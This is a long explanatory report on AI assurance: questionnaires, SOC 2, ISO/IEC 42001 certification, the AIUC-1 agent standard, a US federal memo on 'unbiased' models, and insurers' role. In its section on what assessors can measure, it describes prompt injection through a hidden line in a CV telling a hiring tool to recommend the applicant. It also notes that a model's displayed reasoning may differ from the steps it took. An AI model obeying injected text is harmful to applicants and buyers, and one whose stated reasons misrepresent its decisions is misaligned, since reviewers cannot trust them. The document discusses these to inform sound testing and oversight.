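# AI assurance requirements adopted before there were methods to meet them

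## Who asks for AI assurance, and what the words mean

AI assurance is evidence, produced for others to use, that an AI system or the organisation behind it meets a stated requirement. It may be for a city government about to buy a chatbot, an insurer deciding whether to renew an employer's policy, or a regulator. New York City requires a bias audit of certain hiring software, and the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to write technical documentation. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the term to accountancy, from which it spread to cyber security and quality management. The paper divides the work into measuring what a system does, evaluating the measurements, and communicating the result to the people who have to rely on it.

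Evaluation requires criteria, and for AI these are often missing. According to the same guide, "Without standards we have advice, not assurance." Eighteen months later, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) still described the technical standards for AI as under development, which left it unclear what requirements AI systems or their assessors should meet. Buyers, insurers and lawmakers demanded assurance without waiting for those standards. Such early demands may advance real safety practice, or they may mainly produce paperwork.

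### Statements, and who makes them

"Audited", "certified" and "accredited" differ mostly in who is vouching for whom, though sales material tends to use them interchangeably.

Here, the buyer is the organisation that asks for assurance before a purchase, and the vendor is the one that must supply it. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC define a common vocabulary for these checks in *Conformity assessment* (2020). A check is "first-party" if the vendor performs it, "second-party" if someone with an interest in using the product performs it (usually the buyer), and "third-party" if the checker is independent of the vendor and has no such interest. A check by an outside consultant is still first-party if the consultant works on the vendor's behalf and under its control. "Assessor" is a looser word for any outside party that audits, certifies or rates, whoever pays.

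A self-attestation is a vendor's statement about itself. ISO and IEC call it a declaration. Vendors most often make these statements by answering a security questionnaire, a buyer's list of questions about the vendor's controls. Controls are measures that reduce a risk, such as limits on who can open a customer database.

ISO and IEC define an audit as gathering information and evaluating it objectively to determine how far something meets specified requirements. They add in a note that the requirements are set before the audit begins. This matters for AI because an auditor without requirements can record apparent problems but has no basis for finding that the vendor passed. AI specialists use the word more broadly. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) uses "audit" for technical tests of a system's inputs and outputs, checks on whether a development team completed its required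 steps, inspections by regulators, and studies of a system's effects on society. A vendor who reports "an audit" could mean any of these.

An attestation report gives an accountant's findings on something other than financial statements. Technology buyers most often see SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) reports, which cover whether a service company's controls protect its clients' information. In the *Journal of Accountancy*'s *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the American Institute of CPAs, says that SOC 2 "is not a certification". A licensed accountant examines the controls and signs an opinion, with the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. The examination can cover any combination of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Two vendors' SOC 2 reports may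 therefore cover quite different things, and a buyer learns little without reading them.

Certification is a written statement by an outside body that an organisation, process or product meets a standard. It does not establish whether the certifier itself is reliable, so that is covered by accreditation, a formal finding by another body that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular line of work.

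AI now has a system of certification and accreditation. A company that wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, applies to a certifier such as BSI, the British Standards Institution. UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation service, examined BSI's technical capability and made it the first certifier that UKAS accredited for this standard. BSI (2025) announced the decision on 17 November 2025, along with a parallel accreditation from the Dutch accreditor. UKAS lists one standard for all certifiers of management systems and a second, from 2025, with extra requirements for those who certify AI management systems. Accreditors also have an international body. This was the International Accreditation Forum until it closed on 1 January 2026, and the Forum's archived page *What is certification?* (2021) now directs readers to a successor, the Global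 Accreditation Cooperation.

Such a stack does not show what any AI system will produce when somebody uses it. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, covering how an organisation runs its policies and reviews. BSI's certificate concerns those policies and reviews, and UKAS's accreditation concerns BSI. ISO and IEC also caution that an attestation carries no contractual or legal guarantee of its own.

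The UK government considered having a body certify the methods that assessors use, such as a procedure for bias audits. It held back in its 2025 roadmap, partly because certification might risk "inferring consensus where it does not exist". Accountants have a general standard, ISAE 3000, for assurance work outside financial accounts. Esther Mallowah, head of technology policy at the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), thinks assessors can apply it to AI, but in ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) she leaves open whether it is enough.

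### Process, documents, outcomes

Requirements also differ in what they demand. For a tool that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview, a process requirement obliges the vendor to do something, such as test for bias before each release. A document requirement obliges the vendor to hand over a document, such as the test report. An outcome test requires a measurable result. It might limit a car's grams of pollutant per mile, or require that no group's recommendation rate from the hiring tool fall below nine tenths of any other's. A technology-forcing rule requires a result that nobody can yet achieve, in order to make industry find a way.

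A vendor can fully meet the process and document requirements with a tool that fails the outcome test. For example, the vendor could test the tool before each release, get poor results, and hand over a report that includes them.

Process requirements are also much easier to write early. The UK government's 2024 guide uses a bias audit as its example and lists what the parties would have to settle: what "bias" and "fairness" mean in this context, which governance processes should be in place, how to measure bias, and what result is good enough to deploy the system. The guide includes the question "Is some bias acceptable?" but doesn't answer it. A lawmaker or a purchasing department can require a vendor to have a process without settling the definitions, the method of measurement, or the acceptable result.

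Freiberger and Buchmann (2024), in *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, found many definitions of fairness in the research literature, some of them contradictory, and no common standard at that time for auditing AI. To see how two definitions can conflict, suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that needs a licence, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women hold one. A tool that recommends all the licence holders and nobody else makes no mistakes, so it passes a test of equal error rates. But it recommends men 50% more often than women, so it fails a test of equal selection rates. To pass the second test, it would have to reject some men who hold the licence or recommend some women who do not, which can make it fail the first.

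### How a requirement spreads

Requirements usually come from someone with a reason to want them, such as insurers, who pay when things go wrong. An employer with liability cover for employment disputes may face a claim from a rejected applicant. According to the law firm blog Traverse Legal's *AI Governance Policy*, underwriters (who decide whether to offer cover and at what price) now ask such employers whether they use AI in hiring and whether anyone has tested it for bias. Rosanes (2026), in *Shadow AI risk widens as governance frameworks lag behind*, asked a broker at Gallagher what underwriters want at renewal. The law firm Fenwick lists application questions among the places where insurers are narrowing their cover for AI.

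Insurers' practice is uneven. A British broker told Insurance Business, in *Your client's staff are pasting data into ChatGPT*, that insurers have no consistent set of questions about how clients use AI. An industry source in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* called AI governance "directional rather than formalized" as an underwriting criterion.

From there the requirement moves down the supply chain. The spread of ISO 9000, an older family of quality-management standards, is an example. By the end of 2003, more than 560,000 sites in 152 countries held ISO 9000 certificates. Firms in Europe were the first to seek them in large numbers. On one common account, these firms then required certificates of their suppliers, including some abroad, and firms in the suppliers' countries that did not export to Europe later took up the standard too. *Global Diffusion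 of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* tested this account on a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries, and the results were consistent with the standard spreading partly from customers to their suppliers. Standards can also spread in other ways. *Global competition, institutions, and the diffusion of organizational practices* (Guler, Guillén and MacPherson, 2002) studied ISO 9000 certification in 85 countries and considered both coercive pressure, which comes from parties a firm depends on, and normative pressure, which comes from shared ideas of how a proper firm behaves.

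Templates speed up the adoption of these requirements. When the city of San José asked AI companies about privacy and data use, the vendors hesitated to reply. City staff found that other governments had the same trouble, and about 50 agencies met in November 2023, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. In March 2024 the group, known as the GovAI Coalition, published a set of documents that any organisation could use. One was the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. By August 2025 the coalition counted over 850 member agencies, and its members were writing their own AI policies from its templates. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report in *Disclosure or Marketing?* that more than 300 public bodies use the FactSheet and that a vendor now has to complete one to join the coalition or sell to its members.

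A template saves a small town from writing its own 23 questions, but the town then asks questions that someone else had a reason to ask. One city finance specialist whom Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed wanted to know how a product would solve the problem, and added, "I don't care about the programming, or what program you use". That is a sensible thing for a buyer to want, but much of the form has other purposes.

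A requirement can end up far from the concern that prompted it, as an invented example shows. An insurer worried about lawsuits asks a large employer whether it tests its hiring software for bias. The employer's purchasing department adds the question to the questionnaire it sends to every software vendor. A payroll company receives the questionnaire and copies the question into the form for its own suppliers. A consultant turns that form into a free template, and a chain of garden centres downloads it before buying a program that forecasts compost sales. The garden centres ask about bias only because the template has a row for it.

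Vendors also depend on their own suppliers. Many build on a large general-purpose model from another company, and when a buyer asks what data went into it, they often cannot find out. The vendors Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed said they were unable rather than unwilling to provide this information, and some answered by stating where their own responsibility ended.

### Four truthful answers

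Suppose four vendors, all selling the hiring tool described above, receive the form with this question: "Do you test your AI system for biased or harmful output?"

| Vendor | What happened | Result | Entry on the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A product manager pasted 40 made-up CVs into the tool one afternoon and read the replies. Nobody kept notes. | Nothing alarming | Yes |
| B | An engineer ran a public set of questions about stereotypes on the underlying model, which another company built, without the vendor's own instructions or data. | A score, with no pass mark | Yes |
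| C | Before each release, staff run 2,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name. | The tool recommended one group 4 percentage points less often, and the vendor released it anyway. | Yes |
| D | An independent assessor fixed the method and pass mark in advance, ran 12,000 CVs in five languages and published everything. | 12 summaries with invented or insulting claims; differences between groups within the pass mark | Yes |

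All four companies in the table answered truthfully, because the question covers only whether they test for bias, and they all do. It doesn't cover what the vendor counted as bias, how many cases it tried, whether it tested the product on sale or only a component, who did the testing, or what they found. Vendor C's "yes" is as true as D's, even though C has good evidence that its own tool treats applicants unequally.

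The number of cases alone makes a large difference. Suppose the tool writes something harmful about one applicant in every thousand. The chance that 40 randomly chosen CVs produce no harmful output is 0.999 to the power of 40, or about 96 per cent, so A's test would almost certainly miss the problem. In a run of 12,000, the assessor should expect to see it about twelve times. A's chance of finding the problem is probably lower than this calculation suggests, because the product manager made up the CVs rather than sampling them at random.

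The form reduces all this to a "yes" because a purchasing officer with sixty vendors needs answers that are easy to compare. Replacing the tick-box with an open text box helps only if someone can judge the text. The FactSheet has open boxes, and one vendor wrote "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which A and C could both have written honestly. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a FactSheet is complete, and each government has to judge for itself whether the answers are accurate or technically sound.

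A spent an afternoon and D paid for a large study, but both get the same result on this form. If A repeats its afternoon's work every year because the questionnaire is due, and never changes the tool as a result, that is compliance theatre, meaning activity that satisfies a requirement on paper without reducing the underlying risk. If C has a written policy against releasing a tool with such a gap, and its staff release one anyway, that is decoupling, a mismatch between formal policy and daily practice (or between a practice and its intended result). If D had paid the assessor to look only at English CVs and then advertised the tool as independently proven fair, that would have been audit-washing, which means using a weak or narrow audit to present a system as sound.

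### Three positions

People who accept everything above still disagree about whether a buyer should send the question. Some think demand has to come first, because vendors and assessors will not pay to develop good tests until customers insist on evidence that nobody can yet supply. Others expect vendors to meet an early demand in the cheapest way the wording allows, producing more forms and badges without changing their systems. A third group thinks timing matters less than whether the requirement names a result that someone can measure, and whether the person measuring it is competent and free to report a failure.

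## What the AI questionnaires and certificates demand

Real questionnaires can run to hundreds of questions, usually based on a published list of controls. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security guidance for cloud computing, produced one such list for AI. Its *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) contained 243 control objectives, each a statement of something a company should have in place. The Alliance had replaced it by June 2026, when Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) described the new version. In an article for the Alliance, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, Bregkou (2026) counts 247 objectives in 18 domains, which range from data-centre security to protecting the models themselves, a domain with 13 objectives.

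### Lists of questions

Vendors answer a questionnaire that goes with the matrix, the AI-CAIQ (AI Consensus Assessment Initiative Questionnaire), which now has 320 questions. The October 2025 edition, Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.0.2* (2025), lists the questions beside control specifications such as "Implement model integrity checks". A vendor could claim to meet that specification whether it compares a model file with its recorded fingerprint once a year or every time the model loads. Asking 320 questions instead of one leaves less room for empty answers, but vendors can still give them.

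The matrix helps vendors who cannot answer for their suppliers. It has separate guidelines for companies that build models, companies that build applications on top of them, cloud providers and customers, so a firm that rents its model from another company can point to the controls that company is responsible for.

A vendor reaches Level 1 of a scheme named STAR for AI by submitting its own answers to the Alliance's registry. According to Bregkou, Level 2 requires an outside audit. Manimbo and Sigman (2026), who work for Schellman, an American certifier that sells these audits, describe Level 2 in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate combined with the questionnaire's controls and a scoring service named Valid-AI-ted. If Level 2 requires nothing else, the outside auditor examines how the company manages AI, while the vendor's answers about particular AI controls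 get a score. A buyer who sees "Level 2" in a sales deck should ask which controls an auditor tested.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* directs auditors who do examine the controls to verify the contracts that govern datasets, assess whether safeguards such as bias mitigation are in place, and review any SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 report the company already has. But a safeguard can be in place and not work, and an auditor who relies on an earlier report carries over any gaps in it.

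Bregkou also compares the matrix with five other frameworks. For each of the 247 objectives, she reports whether each framework covers it fully, partly or not at all.

| Framework | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4 (a German government catalogue for AI cloud services) | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1 (a private standard for AI agents) | 70 | 73 | 104 |
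| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| US risk-management framework for AI (NIST) | 18 | 119 | 110 |

Companies use tables like this to reuse evidence, so that one policy document can serve several audits. The numbers measure overlap between texts, and nobody had to test an AI system to produce them. They also depend heavily on what each document leaves out. Of the 104 objectives missing from AIUC-1, 97 concern matters such as physical security and staff vetting, which that standard deliberately leaves to other certificates.

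Older questionnaires now have AI sections too. Two examples are the SIG, a vendor-risk questionnaire from the membership organisation Shared Assessments, and the HECVAT, which universities send to their suppliers.

### A public buyer's list

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order requiring the large language models that US federal agencies buy to follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". A model should be truthful when a user wants facts, and should admit uncertainty where the evidence is thin. It should also be politically neutral, and developers should not build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user can readily see them or has asked for them. That December Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), with instructions for agencies on how to put these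 principles into contracts.

The principles concern what a model writes, so they read like outcome requirements. The evidence that agencies collect is mostly documents. Every agency buying a language model must request four things:

- the developer's acceptable use policy
- "cards", the summaries in which developers describe a model, a system or its data
- guides for users
- a way for users to complain about outputs that break the principles, for which a general inbox is enough

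An agency may also ask the vendor for the results of the vendor's own bias tests and the method behind them. Vought gives the example of paired prompts on political topics. The agency can request benchmark scores, the standing instructions that shape the model's answers, the kinds of output that the filters block, and a list of any training done outside the United States. Vought advises that, where they can, agencies avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

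Vought's memo gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies. Under the memo, they should mark the requirements as material to the contract, which lets them terminate it if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Vought did not specify a test or score that would establish a violation. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors assess their own systems under this arrangement. She writes that a budget-office memo from April 2025 called for independent evaluation of AI purchases, and the new memo does not mention it. She also points out that Vought set no minimum level of detail for the cards. Her example is xAI's card for Grok 4.1, which did not contain the word "bias". That card would still seem to satisfy the minimum list.

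Vought has a practical reason for keeping the requirements loose. Agencies often buy through resellers and software integrators, and what these firms can find out depends on whether the developer cooperates. A stricter list might have left more items unanswered. But under the loose requirements, two agencies could receive very different evidence about the same model and both be in compliance.

### ISO/IEC 42001

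ISO and IEC published their management standard for AI in December 2023 (ISO, 2023). National bodies have since adopted it unchanged, including the Bureau of Indian Standards, as *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), and the Slovenian standards body SIST (2026), which published the European adoption in May 2026.

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which share their numbering, titles and much of their wording with ISO's other management standards. Clause 4 requires a company to identify who has a stake in its use of AI and decide which parts of its business the management system will cover. Clause 5 requires its leaders to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 6, which contains most of the material specific to AI, requires the company to assess its AI risks, decide how to treat them, assess how its systems could affect individuals and groups, and set objectives. Clauses 7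 and 8 cover resources, skills, records and carrying out the plans. Clause 9 covers monitoring, internal audits and management reviews, and clause 10 covers correcting any problems found.

Under the standard's definitions, an objective is a "result to be achieved", and the organisation sets its own AI objectives, consistent with its own policy. The standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes". It is meant to fit any organisation, of any size, that provides or uses AI, so a fixed error rate for CV-screening tools would not have suited it.

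Annex A follows the clauses and lists controls. Ami Mohandas, writing for the organisation Women in CyberSecurity, counts 38 of them under nine objectives. A company does not have to adopt them all. It writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it has included or excluded and gives the reasons.

The company also chooses what the certificate covers. According to Manimbo and Sigman, it first decides whether it is a developer, a provider or a user of AI, because how far each control applies depends on that role. It then names the products, services or processes to certify, and selects and adapts the controls for them. The resulting certificate has an explicit scope and lists the AI systems by name.

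A certificate's scope can be narrow. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced its certificate in November 2024 for four services, including one that turns speech into text and one that gives customers access to large language models. Customers could learn nothing about other AWS services from that certificate. Similarly, a company that sells a hiring tool and a meeting-notes tool could certify its management of the notes tool alone. This is legitimate, but buyers who see only the badge on the website and don't read the scope will not notice the limit.

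Even for systems within its scope, the certificate does not cover results. Vendor C, which released its hiring tool despite the gap between groups, could hold the certificate if its staff had assessed the risk, recorded the decision to accept it, and kept the matter under review. An auditor who found all that in order could not fail the tool on its scores, because the standard sets no passing score. AWS reports that its first yearly follow-up audit, in November 2025, ended with "no findings". This means that the auditor found no fault in how AWS manages the services, not that the speech software passed a test.

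#### Who certified before there were rules for certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). It supplements the general rules for certifiers with requirements for those who certify AI management systems. ISO's reason is that auditors need specialised knowledge and clear rules before they can judge how a company manages AI.

Certifiers did not wait for it, and AWS got its certificate eight months earlier. AWS described the certificate as accredited, so some accreditor had presumably judged a certifier competent under the general rules. Schellman describes itself as the first certifier that ANAB, an American accreditor, approved for ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS moved more slowly, and in September 2025 it still had a committee working to "define what good looks like" in this kind of certification, while its staff observed certifiers at work in Britain, the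 United States, China and India. Seven certifiers, including BSI and Schellman, were close to approval, and twelve more were waiting.

Early certificates had some value because the general rules already covered impartiality and the conduct of audits. But early auditors had no agreed statement of what an auditor has to know about AI, so two certificates from 2024 could reflect quite different scrutiny, and a buyer would have had no way to tell.

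By November 2025 a director of BSI was describing the market as "becoming crowded". An official count of certificates is harder to find. *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of ISO's yearly figures by the certification firm GlobalSTD, gives totals for 16 standards but not for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI, which sells the certificate, states that 26% of organisations are taking steps to align with the standard, but this figure is not a count of certificates.

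### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American firm, wrote its standard for AI agents, which take actions such as issuing refunds or editing records. In July 2026 it reproduced the current edition in its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The edition's 51 requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and risks to society.

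Much of the list resembles an ordinary security questionnaire. A vendor must write data policies, control access, keep logs, and prepare plans for three kinds of failure. Six of the requirements differ in that outside experts must test the agent itself at least every three months. These tests cover deliberate attacks, harmful output, output outside the agent's intended scope, invented facts, risks the customer has defined, and "tool calls", the steps by which an agent operates other software.

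In AIUC's example, an agent might issue a refund that nobody authorised. The vendor restricts the agent to approved payment tools, caps the size or number of transactions, and keeps records of every call. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The test report records the acceptance criteria, the findings, the repairs and the second test, and the bank buying the agent decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. This is much closer to evidence about a product than anything an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has to collect. It also covers the finished system, whereas vendor B tested only the underlying model. AIUC argues that testing the model alone cannot establish whether the finished system has adequate controls.

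The requirements are less demanding for the most severe risks. On misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear harm, a vendor has to "implement or document guardrails". Documentation may be accepted because the developer of the underlying model builds most of these guardrails, but this lets a vendor meet the requirement by describing another company's work.

AIUC also has more than one role in its own scheme. Auditors from a list that AIUC publishes check the vendor's controls, a service offered by BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. AIUC performs the technical tests, reviews the auditors' material and issues the certificate. In the ISO system, different organisations write the standard, certify companies and accredit the certifiers. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods could be "a source of correlated false confidence".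 This warning applies to its own scheme, because every certificate depends on AIUC's tests.

AIUC also claims less for its certificate than buyers may expect. It told the Board that certification differs from assurance, and it reserves "deployment-specific assurance" for a judgment on whether the controls suit a particular use and work there. On this view, a certified agent can still be unsafe in a given bank, because the bank connects it to other data and gives it other permissions. Changing the model or instructions after the test can also make it unsafe, which is one reason for the three-month interval.

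### What assessors can measure in 2026

The shortage of technical standards matters more for some items on the form than for others. Four common items are bias testing, resistance to prompt injection, the provenance of training data, and human oversight.

The word "bias" covers different concerns. Vought uses it to mean political slant. AIUC-1 lists it among harmful outputs, alongside angry responses and risky advice. An employer buying a hiring tool wants to know whether the tool treats applicants unequally.

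There is a respectable method for measuring unequal treatment, which vendor C used with its paired CVs. If C's tool reached different decisions in 200 of the 2,000 pairs, favouring the first group in 140 and the second in 60, the gap would be 80 in 2,000, or 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.6 to 5.4. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap that large.

The choice between a difference and a ratio can decide whether a 4-point gap is too large. American government agencies have a rule of thumb for hiring that treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below four fifths of the highest group's. If C's tool recommends 50% of one group and 46% of the other, the ratio is 0.92 and the tool passes. If it recommends 10% and 6%, the gap is still 4 points, but the ratio is 0.6 and the tool fails. The conflict between definitions of fairness that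 Freiberger and Buchmann described is a further difficulty.

The rule of thumb doesn't help an agency decide whether a chatbot's essays on tax are neutral. If paired prompts showed that the model writes more warmly about one side, the agency would still have to decide how much warmth is too much. AIUC-1's requirements for outside testing of harmful output don't include a score either. They mention benchmarks like ToxiGen, a public collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. A hiring tool could do perfectly on ToxiGen and still recommend fewer women.

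**Prompt injection** is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a model is supposed only to read. For example, an applicant might add a line to his CV, in white type on a white page, instructing the hiring tool to recommend him. Testers look for the weakness by attacking the system themselves. AIUC-1 calls for such testing at least quarterly and suggests that vendors start from a classification of attacks by NIST, the US standards institute. The classification gives testers attacks to try but doesn't specify how many failures are acceptable.

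A pass is difficult to interpret because it depends on how hard the tester tried. If an attack succeeds on average once in 200 attempts, a tester who makes 100 attempts has a 61% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who makes 1,000 has a 99% chance of at least one. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but real attackers learn from their failures, so it probably understates the attacker's chance of success. A meaningful pass mark would need to specify the number of attempts and the tester's skill, and the AIUC-1 text on attack testing specifies neither.

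Readers can disagree about which controls a list contains. According to Bregkou, the Alliance's matrix had a positive control against prompt injection and AIUC-1's spring 2026 edition did not. AIUC-1's July edition requires testing for prompt injection and detecting it. Whether these requirements amount to the same control is open to interpretation, but a buyer who relied on the comparison table would not know that.

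The strongest available evidence of protection against prompt injection comes from testing the ordinary software around the model. If a payment system refuses every refund above $100, a tester can confirm that the limit holds whatever the model outputs. This test has a clear pass mark, but the limit reduces the damage from an injection and does not prevent one.

**Training-data provenance** is a record of where the data came from and on what terms. An outside test helps less here than with the other three items, because a buyer cannot recover the sources by questioning the finished model. Someone has to keep the records while collecting the data. The Alliance's auditors check dataset contracts and look for a way of tracking consent, but they can only check what the developer kept.

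The other two current lists require less. None of AIUC-1's 51 requirements obliges a vendor to record where a model's training data came from. The closest is a requirement to investigate model suppliers, with data handling and ownership among the suggested topics. Vought lets agencies ask which country a model was trained in but, as Hickok notes, does not have them ask for the sources of the data. As an example of what a leading developer tells buyers, Hickok quotes OpenAI's card for GPT-5, which mentions public internet data, data from partners, and data from users and human trainers, a description that fits a great many models.

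None of the questionnaires or certificates covered here sets a minimum share of documents that must have a recorded source. Such a minimum would be hard to set even if developers kept good records. A developer that had logged a source for 99% of ten billion documents would still have 100 million without one, and whether that is excellent or unacceptable depends on what those documents contain.

Most buyers like the idea of human oversight, and it is easy to write into a form, but AIUC-1 makes much of it optional. Vendors can choose whether to adopt the requirements to flag high-risk output for human review and to give users a way to pause or stop the system. Human approval before a sensitive action is a supplementary control.

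Having a human reviewer is also weak evidence that the review catches errors. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 refunds a day, 10 of them wrong, and a clerk has to approve each one. At 20 seconds each, that takes about five and a half hours. A clerk who approves everything without looking is right 99% of the time but catches no errors, and the vendor can still truthfully report that a human approves every refund.

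One could measure how well a clerk catches bad refunds by slipping known bad ones into the queue and counting how many the clerk stops. AIUC made a related recommendation to the Financial Stability Board, that institutions test whether staff can effectively pause an agent or revoke its permissions. It did not propose a catch rate, and the rate a buyer should want is surely lower for refunds than for drug doses.

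Some guidance calls for companies to log an agent's written reasoning so that reviewers can check it. AIUC advises against relying on this, because the reasoning a model displays may differ from the steps it took. It prefers records of what the agent read, which tools it used and what happened as a result. A clerk who sees only the agent's explanation may approve a refund based on reasons that played no part in the agent's decision.

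## The case for asking before the methods exist

Supporters of early requirements can accept that most tests of AI are immature. They think tests mature when someone needs the results, and that a vendor has little reason to develop a good test for bias or prompt injection while its customers buy without one.

### Who pays for the methods

Advocates of asking first draw their favourite precedents from insurance. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded the Philadelphia Contributionship, a mutual fire insurer, in a city of tightly packed wooden houses. It encouraged brick construction and helped firefighters get better equipment, as Trout, Dattani and Kvist recount in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. When electricity brought new fire hazards, insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories, which researched the risks, wrote standards and certified products. In 1959 insurers set up the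 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which later began rating cars on how well they protect people in a crash. Insurers pay when houses burn, so they gain from safety research that no single homeowner would fund.

Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, and Trout consults for it. They hope to repeat this history. Large customers want a small vendor to have insurance, the insurer wants safeguards before offering cover, and the vendor installs them to win the contract. They cite as an early sign Microsoft's promise in late 2023 to protect customers against copyright claims over its Copilot tools. Within months, OpenAI, Adobe and others offered similar promises. This is good evidence that competition can spread a commitment quickly, but weaker evidence about safety, since a rich company can pay the claims without changing the model.

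AIUC launched with standards, audits and liability cover in one package. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing," Kvist told Fortune (2025). In February 2026 the company announced a policy for an AI agent from ElevenLabs, covering data leaks and financial losses from invented output. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind. But Trout and colleagues admit that "sophisticated risk modeling for frontier AI systems" is still missing, and that insurers who cannot model a risk cannot reward vendors for reducing it. Unlike fire insurers, who could count fires, insurers of AI agents have little claims history, although supporters fairly reply that insurers can only build one by selling policies.

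A government can also create demand by being a customer. In November 2024 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) counted 84 specialist AI assurance firms in the country, compared with 17 in a study the year before. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) also cites signs that British customers were looking to foreign rules, including the EU AI Act and New York's bias-audit law, when buying assurance. To add to the demand, DSIT was writing a free self-assessment tool, AI Management Essentials, and planned to build it into government purchasing.

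So demand does seem to bring assessors, but it is less clear whether it brings methods. DSIT found that nobody was checking whether the products on sale could detect or reduce harm, and it cited a World Privacy Forum review in which 38% of AI governance tools mentioned, recommended or used problematic metrics. A fivefold increase in firms can also mean more bad audits.

The purchasing plan would have been a useful experiment, but it never took effect. DSIT consulted on the tool and analysed 65 responses. The overwhelming majority agreed that a purchasing requirement would give suppliers a strong incentive, though respondents wanted the answers audited, and most thought the requirement could put small firms at a disadvantage. In February 2026, DSIT dropped both the tool and the requirement in its response to the consultation on *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool*.

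The British government now funds methods more directly, and its 2025 roadmap promised £11 million for new ways of assuring AI. A consortium launched in June 2026 will write a code of ethics and a skills framework for assessors. The trade body techUK, which is a member, reports in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that customers want assurance but that there is not yet a profession that can credibly provide it. Supporters of early demand would expect demand to come first. A sceptic could answer that grants can produce methods without requiring vendors to fill in forms.

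Malta tried to build the supply of AI assurance first. In summer 2020 it launched a voluntary certificate for AI systems, with a dedicated regulator and accredited auditors, and expected public buyers, businesses and consumers to create the demand. When Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) reviewed the scheme in *AI Certification*, nobody had applied. One small country's first year doesn't prove much, but supporters of asking first would have predicted this result.

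### A budget, an owner and a record

Asking a vendor the same question every year also leads it to make answering part of someone's job and to budget for the work. Once the answer is in writing, a buyer, an insurer or a court can compare it with what the vendor was doing.

According to Cihon and colleagues, the record matters because some features of a product, which they call "Potemkin attributes", leave no trace that outsiders can see. Only inside information can establish, for example, how thoroughly the developer tested the system before release. Outsiders can detect some other features, including bias, but only by observing the product many times. Cihon and colleagues judged documentation of training data and models to be perhaps the most mature way to verify claims about AI. Methods for checking fairness, safety and security in general were still under development.

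Buyers have a decent argument for asking before the methods exist. Vendors can already keep records, and some, such as records of where training data came from, can't be reliably recreated later. A buyer who asks early preserves evidence that future assessors will need.

The argument does depend on what the buyer asks for. Vendor A spent an afternoon testing its hiring tool and kept no notes, so its "yes" on the form doesn't record what the testing involved. If the buyer had asked for the test report, it would at least have learned that there wasn't one.

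Cihon and colleagues also suggest that while the methods are still changing, an expert body should review the criteria at set intervals, the scheme should have a research budget, and it should lapse if nobody updates it. They would give more weight to requirements that go out of date slowly, such as ethics training for developers, and adjust the technical ones as AI changes. The White House memo on "unbiased" models also has an expiry date, but it sets no pass mark that could be updated.

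### Promises with an audience

Some scholars of corporate social responsibility (CSR) think that signing up to a standard can do good even when a vendor has no intention of meeting it. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen argue that a gap between a company's words and its actions is not necessarily bad. They see talk as a kind of action, and argue that announcing an ideal can move a company towards it even if the company does not fully live up to it.

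The best-documented example is the Equator Principles, voluntary standards for banks that finance large projects such as dams, mines and power plants. Ten banks launched them in June 2003, after campaigners attacked four of the ten over their lending. Joining was easy, and one campaigner complained that a press release was enough. By May 2012 there were 77 members.

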